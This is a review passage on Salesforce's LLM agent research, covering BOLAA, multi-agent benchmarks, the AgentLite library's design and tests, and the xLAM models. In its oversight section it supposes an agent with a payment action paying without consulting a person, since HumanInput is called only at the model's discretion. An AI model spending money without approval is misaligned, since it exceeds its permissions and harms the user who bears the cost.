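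Shopping resembles crafting more than financial analysis, because its steps must happen in order and the agent can't click on a product before it has searched. That makes BOLAA's success seem surprising, but its agents avoid the problems that hurt the teams in PlanCraft, since they don't divide a short task into needless subtasks or use up their budget on discussion. BOLAA's gain is probably better evidence for specialised prompts and restricted actions than for teamwork.

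Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. BOLAA's gains with the OpenAI models fit this finding. Single agents using those models earned rewards above 0.5, but rewards include partial credit, so this doesn't mean they completed more than half the tasks. In the Retroformer tests, text-davinci-003 with ReAct completed only 33% of shopping requests. The threshold is a rough guide at best. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents averaged 34.4%, which is below the threshold, yet the team with an orchestrator did 19% worse.

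According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues tested seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over single agents were often minimal. They attributed about 42% of the failures to system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37% to agents working from incomplete information or conflicting assumptions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs and found that many errors emerged only after agents first saw each other's answers. BOLAA is less exposed to these problems because its agents have narrow roles and don't debate, but it also lacks the cross-checking that debate can provide.

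Xiong has since co-written studies of both approaches. In *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model designs a new team of agents for each problem. The system first tries four simple methods, including step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over several such attempts. Over five rounds, the model then splits the problem into subtasks, assigns agents to them and criticises the outcome. Finally, it picks one of the nine resulting answers. With GPT-4o, the system averaged 42.0% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, compared with 27.1% for step-by-step reasoning. Most of that gain came from the mathematics test, which had only 24 problems and where the score rose from the equivalent of two correct answers to eight.

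When Ke and colleagues left out the four simple methods and used only the custom-built teams, the average fell to 30.5%, about the same as the 30.0% that a single agent reached by majority vote. On questions that required searching the web, the full system scored 37.3%, compared with 37.2% for a debate and 36.1% for the majority vote.

In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single agent for research that takes many searches. They contrast this agent, which chooses each action based on the context, with teams whose agents have predefined roles in a fixed workflow, a description that fits BOLAA. The best version of their agent scored 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.

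In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) returned to teams, but included a setting that limits the system to at most one sub-agent. They trained an orchestrator to lay out the whole team in a single step, rewarding it for correct final answers. They also built a benchmark that varies one feature of a task at a time, such as how many steps depend on each other, how many parts are independent and how much information is misleading. The benefit of a team depended on the structure of the task, how the answers were checked and the ability of the models. In their pilot experiments, using several agents often helped little, even on hard problems from AIME, the mathematics contest used to test MAS-ZERO.

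## AgentLite: a software library, its tests and its demonstrations

BOLAA's controller seems to have suited only the shop it was built for. AgentLite followed six months later with general parts for building other agents and teams of agents. Liu and colleagues wrote it because they found existing libraries hard to alter for research. LangChain, a large toolkit for language-model applications, came with several ready-made types of agent, but adding a new type required working through a lot of surrounding code. AutoGen hard-coded how an agent reasons, and its agents could cooperate only by conversing and running programs.

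### Thinking as an action

An AgentLite agent consists of a prompt generator, a language model, a set of actions and a memory. The prompt generator combines a description of the agent's role, its instructions, its list of actions, any worked examples and the record of the task so far. The model replies with the name of an action and its inputs. The memory stores each action and the resulting observation for the next prompt.

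A developer adds an action by writing a name, a description, a note on each input and the code to run. The model receives everything except the code. In an example from the code repository, Liu and colleagues describe a Wikipedia search to the model in one sentence and advise it to keep the search string simple.

AgentLite's main design choice is to treat thinking as an action. The model writes its reasoning as the Think action's only input. The action's code only returns a stock reply, but the reasoning stays in the agent's memory. Adding Think to a plain agent turns it into a ReAct agent, and Liu and colleagues suggest making Plan and Reflect actions the same way.

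These equivalents are only approximate. In ReAct's question-answering runs, a thought came before every action, whereas a model with a Think action can skip it unless the prompt requires it. PlanAct needs a plan at the start, which a Plan action alone doesn't guarantee. A Reflect action would let an agent criticise its work during an attempt, but Reflexion and Retroformer also need code that evaluates the attempt and starts another.

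### The manager and its team

A manager agent is an ordinary agent whose actions are other agents. It hands out each subtask in a TaskPackage, a record with six main fields: the instruction, the completion status, the name of the agent that created it, a timestamp, the answer and the name of the agent that carries it out. The manager sends one package and waits for the answer before it writes the next, so it can respond to a poor result but can't have two agents working at once. A manager can also be a member of another manager's team.

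A developer can set the order of work in the manager's prompt. In another example from the repository, the manager has one agent that searches Wikipedia and one that searches the web with DuckDuckGo. Its role description includes an instruction to try the Wikipedia agent first and the other if that fails. When asked what Salesforce is famous for, the manager first passed the question to the Wikipedia agent. In BOLAA, ordinary code presumably made such choices. A language-model manager is easier to adapt to a new team of agents, since a developer can rewrite its prompt, but it can choose badly.

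Online Painter, one of the paper's five demonstration programs, uses a manager, a search agent and a painter agent. A user names an object to paint. The manager uses a TaskPackage to ask the search agent what the object looks like. The search agent queries DuckDuckGo or Wikipedia and returns a description through Finish, the action every agent has for ending a task. The manager puts the description in a second TaskPackage for the painter agent, which passes the description to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The manager finishes once the picture is ready.

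Even without thinking steps or mistakes, this takes seven calls to the language model, three for the manager and two for each of the others. A single agent with the same tools could search, paint and finish in three calls. The team might still produce better pictures, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the two.

### Demonstrations with people in them

In the other four demonstrations, agents answer questions about an image, solve mathematics problems with the online calculator WolframAlpha, play chess, and give the views of Socrates, Confucius and Aristotle on questions such as what to pursue in life. These programs show that developers can build quite different agents with a few lines of code. Liu and colleagues don't report how often they ran the programs or how often the programs failed.

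The paper describes the philosopher agents' answers as grounded in the philosophers' literary work, but the printed code for Socrates gives the agent no texts to consult. It only tells the model that it is Socrates and knows "Socrates's Book and Thought" very well, though Socrates left no writings.

Several of the programs involve a person, which AgentLite also handles through an action, HumanInput. This action shows the user a question from the model and returns the typed reply as an observation. In a team, a "human agent" can do the same for the manager.

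HumanInput is a convenient way to take instructions, but by itself it doesn't guarantee oversight, because the person is consulted only if the model calls it. An agent that also had an action for making payments could pay without asking. To prevent that, a developer would have to write code that blocks the payment until someone approves it. The chess program does guarantee the person a turn, because its code alternates between the two players whatever the model writes.

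### What 959 lines can show

Liu and colleagues compare AgentLite with four other libraries by the size of their core code and by five features.

| Library | Lines of core code | Splits up tasks | Coordinates several agents | Extendable reasoning | Memory module | Prompt module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLite | 959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrewAI | 1,504 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
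| Camel | 4,987 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| AutoGen | 8,966 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| LangChain | 248,650 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher could read AgentLite's 959 lines in an afternoon, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to change how an agent works. But the count leaves out code that AgentLite borrows. In the repository, Liu and colleagues credit LangChain's tools for the examples and for the library's calls to language models, so AgentLite depends partly on the largest library in the table. A library may also be longer because it connects to more services, and short code isn't always easy to change.

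The features are harder to interpret. AgentLite's developers chose them, and AgentLite is the only library with all five. A dash can mean that a library has no separate module for something or that the module is hard to change, and how hard it is to change is a matter of judgement. LangChain is marked in the table as having extendable reasoning, although the paper describes it as "over-complicated" for researchers who want to add new types of reasoning. The paper has no direct test, such as timing researchers as they build the same new design in each library.

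### Testing models inside AgentLite

The paper's two benchmark tests use single agents and vary only the language model. They don't involve the manager agent or any other library. The table gives accuracy on HotPotQA at each level of difficulty, with the F1 score in brackets, and the average reward on 251 WebShop requests.

| Model | HotPotQA, easy | HotPotQA, medium | HotPotQA, hard | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
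| GPT-3.5 (16k) | 35% (0.410) | 25% (0.330) | 20% (0.283) | 0.522 |
| GPT-4 | 47% (0.611) | 48% (0.610) | 38% (0.527) | 0.676 |
| GPT-4-32k | 46% (0.625) | 54% (0.644) | 37% (0.520) | 0.681 |
| xLAM-v0.1 | 45% (0.532) | 46% (0.547) | 36% (0.455) | 0.524 |

GPT-4-32k is a version of GPT-4 that can process more text at once. Liu and colleagues write that it performs "much better than other LLMs" in WebShop, especially on hard tasks, and credit its longer context. The scores are weak evidence that the longer context helped. GPT-4-32k led GPT-4 by 0.005, which over 251 requests adds up to little more than one perfect purchase. It was 0.022 ahead on the 69 hard requests and 0.001 behind on the 182 easy ones. On HotPotQA, it was more accurate than GPT-4 only at the medium level.

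The team made xLAM-v0.1, Salesforce's own model, by training Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, on trajectories from several environments. On HotPotQA, xLAM-v0.1 came within two percentage points of GPT-4's accuracy at every level and beat GPT-3.5 by at least ten, but in WebShop it only matched GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues take its lead over GPT-3.5 as a sign that such training is necessary. They didn't test the original Mixtral, though, so the lead could also come from Mixtral itself.

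### Other researchers' tests

In an outside comparison, Shen and Shen (*Auto-SLURP*, 2025) built the same personal assistant in four libraries, using GPT-4, and gave it 100 requests, such as emailing John to say that the user is on leave. A manager passed each request to an agent that worked out what the user wanted. Other agents put times and places into a standard format, picked the right online service and sent it the command.

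The AgentLite version completed 46% of the requests, compared with 44% for AutoGen, 32% for LangGraph (a library built on LangChain) and 21% for Camel. It cost $0.55 per request, while AutoGen cost $0.80 and LangGraph $0.14. Shen and Shen attribute AgentLite's result to the way it alternates between thinking and acting. AgentLite completed only two more requests than AutoGen, so the test doesn't establish which is better. The test offers some evidence about the manager, since none of AgentLite's failures came from the manager picking the wrong agent, an error that contributed to 53% of LangGraph's failures.

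In all four libraries, the agent that interpreted the request was a major source of failure, and in AgentLite it contributed to 69% of the failures. Shen and Shen tried to fix this in the AutoGen version by fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for that role, which raised the share of requests the assistant completed from 40% to 62%. That gain was much larger than the difference between the two best libraries.

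AgentLite has also been used for other experiments. Lim and Mueller (2025), in *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, used it to run BOLAA's five single-agent designs on HotPotQA, with a limit of ten steps. They were testing a product from their company, Cleanlab, that scores how trustworthy an answer is. Withholding low-scoring answers cut wrong answers by 56.2% for the zero-shot agent but by only 10.0% for PlanReAct. Cleanlab had an interest in the result, but AgentLite is meant for this kind of experiment, which changes the agent's design and keeps the rest the same.

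Development of the library has slowed or stopped. SourcePulse's tracking page *AgentLite by SalesforceAIResearch*, probably from mid-2025, shows no code changes in the previous six months and no recent bug reports or proposed changes. By early 2026, the repository had 118 commits from nine contributors.

### From building agents to training models

The team then turned to the model inside the agent. In September 2024, Zhang, Lan and colleagues released five "large action models" (*xLAM*, 2024), which are language models trained to choose and use tools. Ten of AgentLite's 13 authors worked on them, and Xiong was one of three corresponding authors. The xLAM project trained the actor itself, whereas Retroformer had trained the actor's adviser and kept the actor frozen.

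Zhang and colleagues put much of their work into the data. Existing records of agents' actions came in many formats, so they converted them into one, with the task, the available tools and the result of each step. They shuffled the order of the tools and reworded the instructions so that the models wouldn't depend on a particular layout. They also searched for errors, such as calls to tools that didn't exist or inputs the user had never supplied. They added 60,000 synthetic examples, checking that each tool call had the right format, ran successfully and made sense for the request. They trained the models first to imitate the examples and then with DPO, which Ge and colleagues later used in place of PPO.

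The xLAM paper also includes the comparison missing from AgentLite, between the success rates of the original Mixtral models and those of xLAM models of the same size. The models were tested on about 250 WebShop requests and on ToolQuery, a set of 60 tasks that require looking up information on weather, films and academic research.

| Model | WebShop | ToolQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.2% | 16.7% |
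| xLAM 8x7B | 41.0% | 68.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| xLAM 8x22B | 39.0% | 68.3% |
| xLAM 7B | 41.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4 | 37.5% | 75.0% |

The smaller Mixtral improved greatly on both tests. The larger one improved a lot on ToolQuery, which Zhang and colleagues describe as new to the models, but barely improved on WebShop. The seven-billion-parameter xLAM had the best WebShop result. In the Retroformer experiments, a model of that size had done worse than GPT-3 on shopping tasks even after training, so size alone doesn't explain why small actor models were weak in 2023. The xLAM model had a newer base model and far more varied training data.

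When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the ToolQuery prompts in the format of xLAM's training data, the largest xLAM scored 73.3% and GPT-4's score fell from 75.0% to 56.6%. An agent's score evidently depends partly on whether the surrounding software presents the task in a format similar to the model's training data, so it is hard to judge a library and a model separately.

Salesforce has continued in this direction. Mexico Business News' *Salesforce Expands xLAM Portfolio, Enhances AI Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported new versions of xLAM that could hold longer conversations with users. In September 2026, after Xiong had co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, Salesforce launched Koa, a model for managing customer relationships. Salesforce made Koa by further training an open Nvidia model on synthetic business tasks, according to Nordqvist's *Salesforce launches Koa, a CRM reasoning model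 built on Nvidia’s Nemotron* (2026).
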